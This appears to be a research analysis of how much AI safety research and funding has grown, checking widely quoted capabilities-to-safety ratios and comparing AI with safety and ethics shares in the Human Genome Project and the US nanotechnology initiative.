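Early lists of safety papers depended heavily on whom their compilers knew to ask. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collects research on the safety of transformative AI. Its compilers asked safety organisations what they had produced and took references from review articles. A list made this way can grow because there are more organisations to ask, and it can easily miss a researcher with no ties to those organisations.

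The denominator, the total number of AI papers, is less of a problem. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts accepted papers from 2017 onwards, including 1,308 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2017. If safety's share was the same that year as in 2019, about four of those papers were on safety. One more would have raised the share by a quarter, so even a perfect count of safety papers could not reliably show a modest jump.

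Funding data start earlier but give contradictory results. Corporate AI investment rose 2.1-fold between 2015 and 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Coefficient Giving's recorded safety grants, excluding its grant to OpenAI, rose 11-fold, which suggests that safety funding grew much faster than investment. But including Elon Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 reduces the growth in safety funding to 18%, a 44% fall relative to investment. Because one donation reverses the result, these data provide little evidence about AlphaGo's effect.

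### GPT-3, ChatGPT and reasoning models

The table applies the test to the three later milestones, with a two-year window for each.

| Milestone | Years compared | Safety papers | Accepted papers | Safety's share | Excess as part of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | ×1.85 | ×1.36 | ×1.36 | 50% |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 2022–2024 | ×7.7 | ×1.8 | ×4.3 | 72% |
| Reasoning models and agents | 2024–2026 | ×4.9 | ×2.5 | ×2.0 | 44% |

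The last row covers only ICLR and ICML. It is based on the assumption that safety's share at those two conferences in 2024 was the same as at all three together.

Safety's share of papers rose by about a third after GPT-3, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 16% to a rise of 118%. The timing doesn't fit a jump either, because the share doubled between 2019 and 2020, before GPT-3 could have had much effect on the papers, and then slipped from 0.71% to 0.66% in 2021. ETO's growth figures and McAleese's headcounts can't settle the question, because neither gives reliable year-by-year changes for this period.

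The only clear jump came after ChatGPT and GPT-4. If safety's share had kept rising at its 2020–2022 pace, it would have reached 1.3% in 2024, or 2.1% at the top of the margin of error. It actually reached 4.2%. Most of the rise came in 2024, as the submission deadlines would suggest. The share grew 1.6-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024.

*Reasoning models and agents.* OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and AI agents spread over the next two years. Safety's share doubled again, growing about 1.5-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026, but it had been rising faster before o1. This looks more like a boom slowing down than a second jump.

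In percentage points, though, the share rose more between 2024 and 2026 (4.2 points) than between 2022 and 2024 (3.2 points). The earlier period has the larger multiple because the share started below 1%.

### Comparing safety papers with investment

Private investment followed a very different path from paper counts, so using it as the denominator changes the results.

| Years | Safety papers | Private AI investment | Safety relative to all papers | Safety relative to investment |
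|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | ×3.3 | ×0.72 | ×2.3 | ×4.5 |
| 2023–2024 | ×3.7 | ×1.45 | ×2.7 | ×2.5 |
| 2024–2025 | ×2.0 | ×2.28 | ×1.5 | ×0.88 |

Private AI investment fell between 2021 and 2023, while safety's share of papers more than doubled. A general investment boom therefore cannot explain the start of safety's rise. Because investment fell, safety papers grew more relative to investment over those two years than they did in number.

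In 2025, the number of safety papers doubled and their share of accepted papers rose by almost half, but the number of safety papers per dollar of AI investment fell by 12%. Stanford HAI says investment in generative AI companies grew by more than 200% to $170.9 billion, so the number of safety papers per dollar of that investment fell by at least a third.

Submission delays complicate these comparisons. Many papers from 2025 report work from 2024, when investment rose by only 45%. Pairing each year's papers with the previous year's investment turns the 12% loss into a 39% gain. On the same basis, the papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 roughly kept pace with 2025's investment surge, if safety's share at those two conferences in 2025 was 6.1%.

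Neither pairing is obviously right. Investment can affect research quickly, for example when a company hires a team, or slowly, when it attracts students who publish years later. A one-year change in the ratio is too sensitive to this timing to show whether safety is growing faster or slower than investment.

### Did safety simply follow the shift to language models?

Safety's share of AI papers could rise without any greater interest in safety if researchers moved into a subject where safety papers are common. Suppose 5% of papers on language models are about safety, compared with 0.5% of other papers. If language-model papers grow from 10% to 30% of the total, safety's overall share rises from 0.95% to 1.85%, even though its share within each subject hasn't changed.

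The effect is stronger because attacks on language models also count as safety research, while attacks on image classifiers don't. Dividing by the number of language-model papers removes much of the problem.

In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify papers about language models from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences. The table shows their counts alongside counts of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

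| Year | Language-model papers | Safety papers | Safety papers per 100 language-model papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 26 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 31 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 101 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 370 | 5.2 |

The last column is a ratio rather than a share, because the two counts cover different conferences and some safety papers aren't about language models. From 2020 to 2023, safety papers grew at about the same rate as language-model papers, so the field's shift toward language models could explain all of the rise in safety's share over those years. The ratio then doubled in 2024.

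Two other counts of language-model papers test whether that result depends on the method. Kostikova and colleagues searched ICLR papers for 90 keywords, including terms for training methods and kinds of reasoning. Khanbayov and Kurban used a program to extract keywords from papers at five conferences, then counted the papers whose keywords contained the phrase "language model". The brackets in the next table show the change in safety papers per language-model paper.

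| Count of language-model papers | 2022–2023 | 2023–2024 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, 77 conferences | ×1.9 (×1.1) | ×1.8 (×2.0) | – |
| Kostikova and colleagues, ICLR only | ×1.8 (×1.2) | ×2.7 (×1.4) | – |
| Khanbayov and Kurban, five conferences | over ×2.8 (under ×0.8) | – | ×3.9 (×1.9) |

The counts disagree about whether safety research grew faster than language-model research in 2023. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 language-model papers a year through 2022 and 944 in 2023, so by their count safety grew more slowly. The other two counts show safety growing slightly faster. All the available comparisons that extend into 2024 or 2025 show safety growing faster than language-model research.

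Measured against all accepted papers, 77% of safety's log growth in 2024 was excess. Measured against language-model papers, the excess falls to 53% using Xia and colleagues' count and 24% using Kostikova and colleagues' count. The second figure may be slightly too low, because ICLR grew faster that year than the three conferences combined. Researchers' shift to language models doesn't explain all of safety's jump, but it probably explains a large part.

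The mix of safety topics also suggests that language models drove much of the growth. *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, the theoretical study of how AI agents should reason and decide, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of these papers rose only from six to about eight, while the conferences nearly tripled in size. If concern about advanced AI had increased all safety research equally, this topic should have grown as fast as the others. However, the counts are tiny, and researchers in agent foundations may prefer to publish elsewhere.

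Safety's extra growth may also reflect a wider interest in the faults of language models. Kostikova and colleagues found that the share of AI preprints about language models rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and early 2025, while papers discussing the models' limitations increased 28-fold. The most common limitation was faulty reasoning, which many researchers study just to make models more useful. Security and alignment became more prominent over the period.

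A better test would divide the number of safety papers about language models by the number of all language-model papers at the same conferences in the same years. Strauss and colleagues come close with their count of generative AI papers, but they don't give yearly shares.

### Language researchers changing conferences

Safety's share at the machine learning conferences could also rise because language researchers now send papers there that they would once have sent to language-processing conferences. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established language researchers. They published about 4% of their papers at general machine learning venues in 2015 and 31% in 2025.

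Jurgens separated changes of venue from changes of subject and found that about half of the gain at machine learning venues, or slightly more, came from researchers publishing on the same topics in different places. They have a good reason to move, since Jurgens estimates that a paper at a general machine learning venue receives 75 to 118% more citations than it would have at a language conference.

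The ten-conference count includes three of the main language conferences. A safety paper that moved from one of them to NeurIPS would therefore raise the three-conference count but not the ten-conference count. Safety's share rose 2.7-fold in both counts between 2023 and 2024, so movement among these conferences cannot explain the jump.

The check is incomplete because *Whose Safety?* leaves out Findings, a publication track for papers that language conferences judge sound but do not accept for the main programme. Established researchers now publish many papers there, and a safety paper that moved from Findings to NeurIPS would look new in both counts.

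### Ethics papers as a comparison

Papers on AI ethics offer another test. They appear at the same conferences, deal with related concerns and went through the same classifiers. If reviewers had become more willing to accept any work on AI's harms, or if the classifiers were more likely to detect such concerns in recent abstracts, the share of papers on ethics should have risen too.

*Whose Safety?* reports that safety papers increased 38-fold between 2020 and 2025 and ethics papers 3.8-fold, so safety grew about tenfold relative to ethics. This comparison doesn't require a figure for the size of the field, because dividing both counts by it would not change their ratio.

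The result also holds for the jump in 2024. Even if ethics had gone from the bottom of its range (5%) to the top (7%) that year, its share would have risen only 1.4-fold. Safety's share rose 2.7-fold, so it would still have grown 1.9-fold relative to ethics.

Ethics researchers also turned to language models and image generators. About 37 papers on racial harms studied generative models in 2025, compared with one in 2020, yet papers on racial harms remained 5 to 7% of ethics papers. A subject can therefore move to generative AI without gaining share. But the comparison with ethics cannot replace the language-model test, because the safety class gained work on attacks when researchers switched from vision models to language models, while the ethics class contained work on bias whether or not it involved language models.

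The comparison would overstate safety's excess growth if safety attracted researchers who would otherwise have worked on ethics. The share of ethics papers at the machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2% by 2025, which hints at such a shift. Even the loss of every ethics paper would not account for safety's rise at these conferences, but researchers moving from ethics to safety could have widened the gap between the two fields.

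### Why timing doesn't prove cause

The 2024 jump followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, but also several other changes. Governments had taken up AI safety in 2023, and *Whose Safety?* notes that the sharpest rise in papers fits accounts that date safety's institutional rise to that year. Universities also gained access to open models that they could study and attack, which Xia and colleagues think probably helped them publish more on language models. ChatGPT may have encouraged some of these changes, in which case its effect was partly indirect.

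Earlier decisions could also have produced part of the rise. A grant from 2021 might pay for a doctoral student whose first papers appear in 2023 or 2024. Those papers would look like a reaction to ChatGPT even if the student had chosen the subject before its release.

Sudden growth is also common in AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban examined 80,814 papers and found that many topics stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years, though reinforcement learning grew smoothly. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose about 13-fold between 2022 and 2024, from 128 to 1,696. Safety papers rose 7.7-fold over the same period.

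Such surges are hard to predict, so nobody can say with much confidence how safety would have grown without ChatGPT. Khanbayov and Kurban used publication patterns from 2017 to 2021 to build a rule for flagging topics likely to surge, then tested it on later years. Of the topics it flagged, 27% later surged, twice the base rate of 13.5%. Extending safety's earlier trend to 2024, as in the test above, gives a useful benchmark but not a reliable forecast.

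Data on individual researchers could provide stronger evidence. The case for a direct effect would be much better if people who had never written about safety began posting safety preprints within months of ChatGPT's release, and did so more often than they took up other language-model topics. The release would explain less of the increase if most of the new papers came from students whose safety projects were already under way in 2022.

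## Checking the capabilities-to-safety ratios used in public argument

Advocates of more safety research often cite one of three ratios: 300 AI researchers for every safety researcher, 30 for every one, or $10,000 spent on AI for every dollar spent on making it safe. The first is about right, although part of the evidence for it was bad. The second is closer to the ratio of papers than the ratio of researchers. The third is far too high for recent years unless "safety" money means only a small part of what funders give.

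A reader can check any such ratio in five steps:

1. Find the first statement of it, ideally in the speaker's own words.
2. Find the year of the data, which may be older than the statement.
3. Write down what each side counts. "Capabilities" may mean the staff of a few companies or everyone who works on AI.
4. Check that the units match. Yearly spending belongs with yearly spending, and public money with public money.
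5. Recompute the ratio from current figures. The smallest estimate of AI activity over the largest estimate of safety work gives the bottom of the range, and the reverse gives the top.

### 300 researchers to one

In a 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, put the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers at 300 to 1. He compared 100,000 capabilities researchers with 300 alignment researchers, which is 333 to 1 before rounding.

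The 300 was McAleese's count of technical safety staff in 2022. Aschenbrenner found it plausible only on a generous count, because he thought many of those people were doing abstract theory or work only loosely related to the main problem. The 100,000 was Aschenbrenner's own guess at a minimum, which he supported by noting that 30,000 people attended ICML in 2021.

ICML's 2021 attendance figure is poor support for Aschenbrenner's guess at the number of researchers, because the conference met online that year and its organisers counted session visitors. His guess was 3.3 times that figure. Applying the same multiple to attendance in a normal year, 9,100 in 2024, gives only about 30,000 researchers, or 100 for each safety researcher in McAleese's count.

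Other estimates show that 300 to 1 was a fair order-of-magnitude figure in 2023. The two workforce estimates used earlier for 2022 were 116,000 and 408,000 researchers. Against 300 technical safety staff, they give ratios of about 390 to 1 and 1,400 to 1. The most inclusive safety estimate for the period, 80,000 Hours' 1,200 people in direct and complementary roles, lowers the ratio to about 100 to 1 with the smaller workforce. The figure is still fair for 2025, when the same method gives ratios between 70 and 1,200 to 1. The closest match to Aschenbrenner's comparison, which sets technical safety staff against researchers with high-impact papers, gives 330 to 1.

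The word "capabilities" is less accurate. Elsewhere in the essay, Aschenbrenner describes the 100,000 as everyone researching machine learning or AI, which includes people who work on crop monitoring or medical scans. If the capabilities count includes only researchers at the top AI companies, the ratio in 2025 was about 8 to 1, though most of the safety staff in that calculation work elsewhere.

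Aschenbrenner also estimated that OpenAI had about 7 people, out of a staff of about 400, on its scalable alignment team, which worked on controlling systems too capable for people to supervise. That is a ratio of 57 to 1, but it compares one team with an entire company. Aschenbrenner noted that not all of the staff were researchers. If half were, the ratio was closer to 28 to 1, and any safety researchers on other teams would lower it further.

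### 30 people to one

The 30-to-1 ratio comes from a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave on March 9, 2023, now online as the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. They co-founded the center, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of digital technology. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris describes "a 30 to one gap" between people "building and doing gain of function research on AIs" and people who work on safety, but he names no source for the ratio. In biology, gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism, such as a virus, new abilities.

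The 30 to 1 ratio is hard to defend as a count of people across the whole field. With 116,000 AI researchers, it would have required about 3,900 people working on safety, more than three times the most inclusive estimate from that time.

The ratio fits papers much better. Assuming steady growth, ETO's figures put broadly defined safety research at about 3.2% of AI articles in 2022, or almost exactly 30 to 1. ETO introduced its safety category two months after the talk, so Harris cannot have used it, but he may have seen a similar count. He may also have been thinking of companies like OpenAI, where Aschenbrenner's numbers give a similar ratio.

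Harris also said in the talk that there was no research on aligning AI systems in the longer term. If he meant this literally, everyone in his count of safety workers must have been working on nearer-term problems. He was probably exaggerating, since McAleese had counted 300 technical researchers the year before.

The ratio is old, whatever its basis. In 2026, ICLR and ICML had about 11 other papers for every paper on safety in the narrow sense.

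### $10,000 to one

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, last edited in January 2026, credits the 10,000-to-1 spending ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It links to a page about him on the website of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, without quoting him or giving a date. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk on what would follow from success in building superhuman machines, gave no ratio, so the attribution remains unconfirmed.

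The ratio is probably based on the wiki's next line, which compares the more than $100 billion that companies spend each year on building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) with about $10 million of philanthropic safety research. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives 10,000.

An earlier version of the page, EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, has the same two amounts but calls the $10 million "public sector" research. Public and philanthropic money are different things, and neither label fits the other numbers on these pages:

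- *Public money.* The earlier version lists $160 million for the American, British and Canadian safety institutes alone. Some of that may cover several years, but the American institute by itself accounts for the full $10 million.
- *Philanthropy.* The later version gives $10 million as Coefficient Giving's safety funding for 2024, which may explain the new label. Coefficient's own total for that year is $168 million.
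- *All safety funding.* The later version estimates $150 million to $400 million a year. Against $100 billion, that gives a ratio between 250 and 670 to 1, on the same page as the 10,000.

With the charitable totals for 2024, roughly $100 million to $205 million, $100 billion of company spending gives between 490 and 1,000 to 1.

One way to reach 10,000 with recent figures is to count only the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, which accounted for about $10 million in 2024, as safety spending. But this compares a single government programme with an entire industry. Of the money the US government spent on AI, the programme and the federal centre for AI standards together received about one dollar in every 290.

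Ten million dollars is also close to old estimates for the whole field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. Private AI investment was $25.7 billion that year, so the ratio would have been about 2,900 to 1. Pairing the old safety figure with a newer, larger investment figure raises the ratio even though the actual split in each year is unchanged.

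The effect can be large when investment grows this fast. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected AI capital spending in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026. Dividing that by $10 million gives a ratio of 60,000 to 1, while dividing it by Manifund's estimate of $1.85 billion in safety funding for 2026 gives about 320 to 1.

None of these calculations includes what AI companies spend on their own safety work, though a claim about how much money goes into making AI safe ought to include it. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research computing during one week of July 2026, which implies a capabilities-to-safety ratio of about 16 to 1 for research computing if everything else counts as capabilities.

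### How the numbers change in repetition

By 2026, two different spending ratios were attributed to Russell. Longterm Wiki gave 10,000 to 1. Harris used 2,000 to 1 in an April 2026 podcast interview and credited it to Russell, according to Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of the episode. In that version, $2,000 goes to making AI more powerful for each dollar spent on making it safe. Summify, in another summary of Harris's argument, gives the same amounts without mentioning Russell alongside them, but there the single dollar goes to AI safety research. That is a narrower category, since making AI safe also includes filtering misuse and monitoring finished products.

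The 2,000-to-1 figure was defensible for 2024, when corporate AI investment was $253 billion, about 1,200 to 2,500 times the two totals for charitable grants. The same comparison gives about 1,200 to 1 for 2025, so the figure was probably out of date when Harris used it.

Longterm Wiki also presents a guess as an estimate. The claim that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30 to 40% a year came from a reader's comment on McAleese's 2025 headcount, but the wiki lists it in a table under the title of McAleese's analysis, as though it were a result of the headcount. The wiki then concludes that safety is growing more slowly than capabilities, which is doubtful if the comparison is with AI researchers in general.

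The same table lists about 45,000 safety papers in its row for papers per year, but that is ETO's total for the six years from 2018 to 2023, which averages 7,500 a year. In 2026 the wiki also still gave ETO's old figure of 2% for safety's share of publications, although later data already pointed to about 3%.

Spending ratios can also be confused with headcount ratios. The wiki's opening summary credits Russell with both the spending ratio and a ratio of 50 to 100 capabilities researchers per safety researcher, but its section on spending credits him only with the spending ratio. A reader who misremembered the 10,000 to 1 spending ratio as a ratio of people would be badly wrong, because 10,000 AI researchers for each of McAleese's 1,104 safety workers would come to 11 million people, more than 15 times the larger workforce estimate.

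Aschenbrenner meant his figure of 100,000 as a minimum number of researchers. In the comments below his essay, one reader treated it as a total that also included developers and entrepreneurs, writing that about 100,000 people in the three groups were endangering humanity.

Some sources repeat the ratio more carefully. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts spending on capabilities at 200 to 1,200 times spending on safety and adds that the ratio depends on how one counts. The 2025 figures give a similar range. Private investment in AI infrastructure, models, research and governance was about 290 times charitable safety grants, and corporate investment was about 1,200 times those grants.

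### The case that the imbalance is large on any count

Advocates can accept all these corrections and still argue that capabilities work is much larger than safety work. The lowest ratios above, all from comparisons that favour safety, are 8 to 1 for people, 11 to 1 for papers and 16 to 1 for one company's research computing.

Aschenbrenner said that reading the research had affected him more than the headcount, because he found very little that dealt with the core difficulty of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. He wanted the best machine learning researchers to work on the problem, with billion-dollar projects on the scale of the American programme that developed covid vaccines. He also saw the size of the AI field as a reason for hope, because it gave safety many potential recruits.

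*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) summarises a cost-benefit analysis by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones instead of comparing safety with capabilities. American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. From this, Jones calculates that spending at least $290 billion a year would be worthwhile for the United States alone, 580 times the world's charitable safety grants in 2025. The conclusion depends on how large the risk is and how far spending would reduce it, but it doesn't require deciding who counts as a capabilities researcher.

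*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* uses a different base, military spending. It argues that a government spending 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on its military must believe the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. This ratio includes no AI spending other than alignment, so it is not a version of the 10,000 to 1 ratio, though the numbers are close. The inference is weak. A government could think two risks equally serious and still spend far more on one because tanks and soldiers cost more than research, or because extra money would do less to reduce the other.

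Even if every ratio shows more capabilities work than safety work, the size of the gap matters to anyone who wants to change it. Raising safety to a third of the total would mean increasing its share about tenfold if the ratio is 30 to 1, which a government might plausibly attempt, but about a hundredfold if it is 300 to 1 and 3,300-fold if it is 10,000 to 1.

### Work that serves both ends

Critics of these ratios object that safety work and capabilities work overlap. Training with human feedback is the standard example. Aschenbrenner describes it as what all the AI companies do to align their current models, and it also makes those models more useful.

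At ICLR and ICML in 2026, counting all the disputed topics, from alignment training to adversarial robustness, as non-safety work raises the ratio almost fourfold, from 11 to 42 other papers for each safety paper. The choice of denominator matters more for money, where it can change the 2025 ratio about twentyfold.

Russell questions a more basic assumption, that safety work is separate from building AI. He calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that someone else supplies the AI and safety researchers then fix it. He wants developers to build systems from parts they understand, so that safety comes from the design, as in aviation and nuclear power. Much of the safety budget would then be inseparable from the engineering budget. Russell still thinks the present effort is too small, and he called for companies that build provably safe AI on a scale comparable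 to today's developers. Their spending would count as both safety and capabilities spending in the ratio.

One reader of Aschenbrenner's essay doubted that more alignment work would help at all, arguing that it is just promising enough to encourage companies to press ahead. The reader preferred to halt AI development until the problem was much better understood. If alignment research does encourage companies in this way, the capabilities-to-safety ratio could fall while the danger rises. But the argument is about the effects of safety work, so it doesn't change the count itself.

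The objection about dual-use work is therefore a good reason to distrust precise ratios, but even a fourfold error would leave a 300 to 1 ratio far from balanced. The objection probably matters most for work inside the companies, where the same team may make a model both more obedient and more useful, and where outsiders have the least data.

The table gives each claim with a recomputed range. For 2025 spending, the low end is a low guess at AI research spending divided by charitable safety grants, and the high end is all corporate AI investment divided by the same grants. The range leaves out companies' own safety budgets.

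| Claim | Basis | Recomputed ratio to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 AI researchers to 1 safety researcher (Aschenbrenner, 2023) | McAleese's 300 technical staff and a guess of at least 100,000 AI researchers | 100–1,400 in 2022; 70–1,200 in 2025 |
| 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team among 400 staff (Aschenbrenner, 2023) | Approximate figures for one team and the whole company | 57 for all staff; about 28 if half did research |
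| 30 people to 1 (Harris, 2023) | No source named | People: as in the first row. Papers: about 30 in the whole literature in 2022; 11–42 at ICLR and ICML in 2026 |
| $10,000 to $1 (credited to Russell) | Over $100 billion of company spending and $10 million described as public or philanthropic | 490–1,000 using 2024 grants; 60–1,200 in 2025 |
| $2,000 to $1 (Harris, 2026, crediting Russell) | Not stated | 1,200–2,500 using 2024 corporate investment; 60–1,200 in 2025 |

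## Safety and ethics shares in other large technology programmes

In the 1990s the two US agencies behind the Human Genome Project spent about 3.6% of its budget on ethical, legal and social research. Federal funders of nanotechnology reported spending 3 to 5% of their research money on health and environmental risks between 2006 and 2010, and 2.4% in 2024. These shares are close to AI safety's 3% share of AI articles, but they measure money instead of papers and cover different kinds of work. Safety probably takes a larger share in industries such as nuclear power and drug development, but nobody can cleanly separate it from the rest of the work.

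### What makes a comparison fair

The safety and ethics share in another technology programme is a useful comparison for AI only if both shares cover the same kind of work, use the same kind of total, and come from similar stages of development.

The most important difference is in the kind of work funded. The genome project's ethics budget paid lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study questions such as whether insurers would turn away people with genes that raise their risk of disease. Researchers on AI bias and privacy do comparable work. Alignment research instead tries to change how the technology itself behaves.

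The choice of total can change the safety share in other programmes as much as it does in AI. A drug company's safety spending is a larger percentage of its research budget than of its sales. Comparing the research-budget percentage with AI safety's share of all AI investment will make AI look worse than it is.

The stage of development affects these comparisons because programmes do safety work at different times. The genome project began its ethics research before there was a complete sequence that could be misused. Drug companies do much of their safety testing late, once they have a compound worth testing in people. AI companies are at both stages, since they sell current models while working out how to control later ones.

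### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) part of the project, announced at a press conference in October 1988 that some of the money would go to studying the project's effects on society.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the Human Genome Project's funders set the share for this research. The NIH began with 3% and moved to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other main funder, planned nothing similar until Senator Al Gore told one of its officials at a 1989 hearing that a set-aside would signal whether the department deserved to be taken seriously. The department then committed 3%. In 1993 Congress made the NIH's 5% a legal minimum.

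Dolan and colleagues mention no calculation of how much research the questions needed. Jean McEwen, a later director of the ethics programme, said that it started "almost as an afterthought", according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2014), which runs the programme within the NIH. The law, as published on FindLaw, lifts the minimum for a year if the institute's director certifies to Congress that too few suitable ethics proposals have come in.

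The share is usually described as "3 to 5%", which is roughly right. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page lists about $1.44 billion for the NIH's part of the project from 1990 to 1999 and $656 million for the department's part. Dolan and colleagues report that by the end of that period, the NIH had spent just over $58 million on ethics research and the department $18.2 million. Those amounts are 4.0% and 2.8% of their respective project budgets.

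The NIH figure probably falls short of 5% because the institute calculates its percentage from a smaller budget. According to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), the 5% applies to the extramural budget, which funds outside researchers. The share was between 5.1% and 5.4% of that budget every year from 2018 to 2021.

The set-aside grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, a 15-fold rise before inflation. The increase in its share from 3% to 5% accounts for about a fifth of that growth on a log scale, and the rest came from the institute's growing budget. Once a law fixes the share, excess growth is close to zero by design, and a rising ethics budget is not evidence that interest in ethics has risen.

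By September 1991 the NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences on topics including fair treatment by employers and insurers, the privacy of genetic information, testing for diseases that doctors can't treat, the history of eugenics and the ownership of genetic data. In 2023, 71% of the money went to research and training grants that outside investigators had proposed themselves.

NHGRI credits this research with influencing the NIH's rules for sharing genomic data, the 2008 law against genetic discrimination, and the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. This is a funder's account of its own programme, and each outcome had other causes. The institute's wording is fairly modest, though; for example, it says the research "contributed momentum" to the 2008 law.

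Other countries adopted similar rules. The Dutch government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and earmarked 4% for social, ethical and legal studies. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have given 2 to 5% of their funding to such work.

The best comparison in AI is the share of papers on AI ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7% at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Both fields study discrimination, privacy and fair access, but one figure is a share of grant money and the other is a share of papers, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

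The genome project's 5% for ethics is a poor guide to how much technical safety work AI needs, because it was for research on the technology's social effects rather than on making it work safely. A closer counterpart to alignment in genetics would be research on stopping a gene therapy from altering the wrong genes, which the ethics programme was not set up to fund.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

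Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where common materials can behave in unusual ways. Some particles are small enough to enter cells, so researchers study whether they are poisonous and how they spread through air, water and the body. This research is more like technical AI safety than genome ethics is, because it also studies hazards that come from the technology's own behaviour.

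The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 to coordinate research across federal agencies. The initiative has no money of its own and can't tell agencies what to fund, so its safety share is the sum of many separate agencies' decisions, whereas Congress set the minimum share for genome ethics.

The table's figures up to 2010 come from *Nanotechnology* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Later figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

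| Fiscal year | Safety research ($ million) | Share of federal nanotechnology funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 3% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimated) | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (requested) | 15.5 | 1.1% |

Funding for nanotechnology safety grew 2.4-fold between 2006 and 2010, while all nanotechnology funding grew about 1.5-fold, from $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion. On a log scale, a little over half of the growth in safety funding was therefore in excess of overall growth. Part of this excess came from wider coverage, because the figures include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission only from 2009. Without those two agencies, safety's share in 2010 would have been about 4.3%, still well above its 2006 level.

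The table leaves out the 2009 economic stimulus, which added $511 million for nanotechnology. Safety research received $12 million of that, or 2.3%, compared with 4% of the regular budget.

By 2024 safety's share had fallen to about half its 2010 level. The category's name changed in that time from "environment, health, and safety" to "responsible development", so the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. If the new category also includes social and ethical questions, as its name suggests, safety research's share fell more than the table shows.

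The president's budget request for 2026 would have cut nanotechnology funding by 36% from its 2024 level and responsible development by 71%. It included no nanotechnology funding for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which had spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, all of it on responsible development. Congress decides how much agencies receive.

An agency's purpose largely determines what share of its budget goes to safety. In 2006 the occupational safety institute spent its whole nanotechnology budget on risks, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent 82%. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science, spent only 6%, but its budget was so large that this was more than half of all the safety money. A national share can therefore fall because one large funder spends a smaller share on safety, even if no specialist agency changes its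 spending.

The NSF also provides the closest comparison with AI, because the agency, year and type of funding are the same. In 2024 it spent $13.5 million of its $453 million nanotechnology budget, or 3.0%, on responsible development. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme accounted for about 0.5% of its AI grants that year. The true gap is probably smaller than the sixfold difference between these shares, because the nanotechnology figure covers relevant projects from across the NSF, while the AI figure covers one named programme.

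ETO's estimate that about 3% of AI articles are about safety is more comparable to the nanotechnology figure, because both classify work by its main subject. The two shares are about the same, but the comparison is between a share of articles worldwide and a share of one government's spending.

### Which nanotechnology projects counted as safety research

The initiative reported $37.7 million of safety research for 2006. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars questioned whether agencies were reporting this research accurately, and members of Congress asked GAO to check. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) reviewed the abstracts or grant applications of all 119 projects that five agencies had listed as safety research, and concluded that 22 of them, worth $6.5 million, were mainly about something else.

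Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to deal with other hazards, for example by improving water filters, cleaning polluted soil or detecting toxic gas in workplaces. Such projects may protect people, but they provide little evidence about whether nanotechnology itself is dangerous. Counts of AI safety papers have the same problem when they include papers that use AI to predict accidents or find weaknesses in ordinary software.

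A change of categories caused much of the confusion. Until 2004 the initiative had a heading for environmental improvement, and many of the 22 projects began under it. The next year's scheme dropped that heading, so agencies put the projects under safety because no other heading fit better. Agencies also had no guidance on how to split one project between two headings. The NSF, which funded 20 of the 22, was the only one of the five agencies to split projects this way, counting part of the cost of its large research centres as safety.

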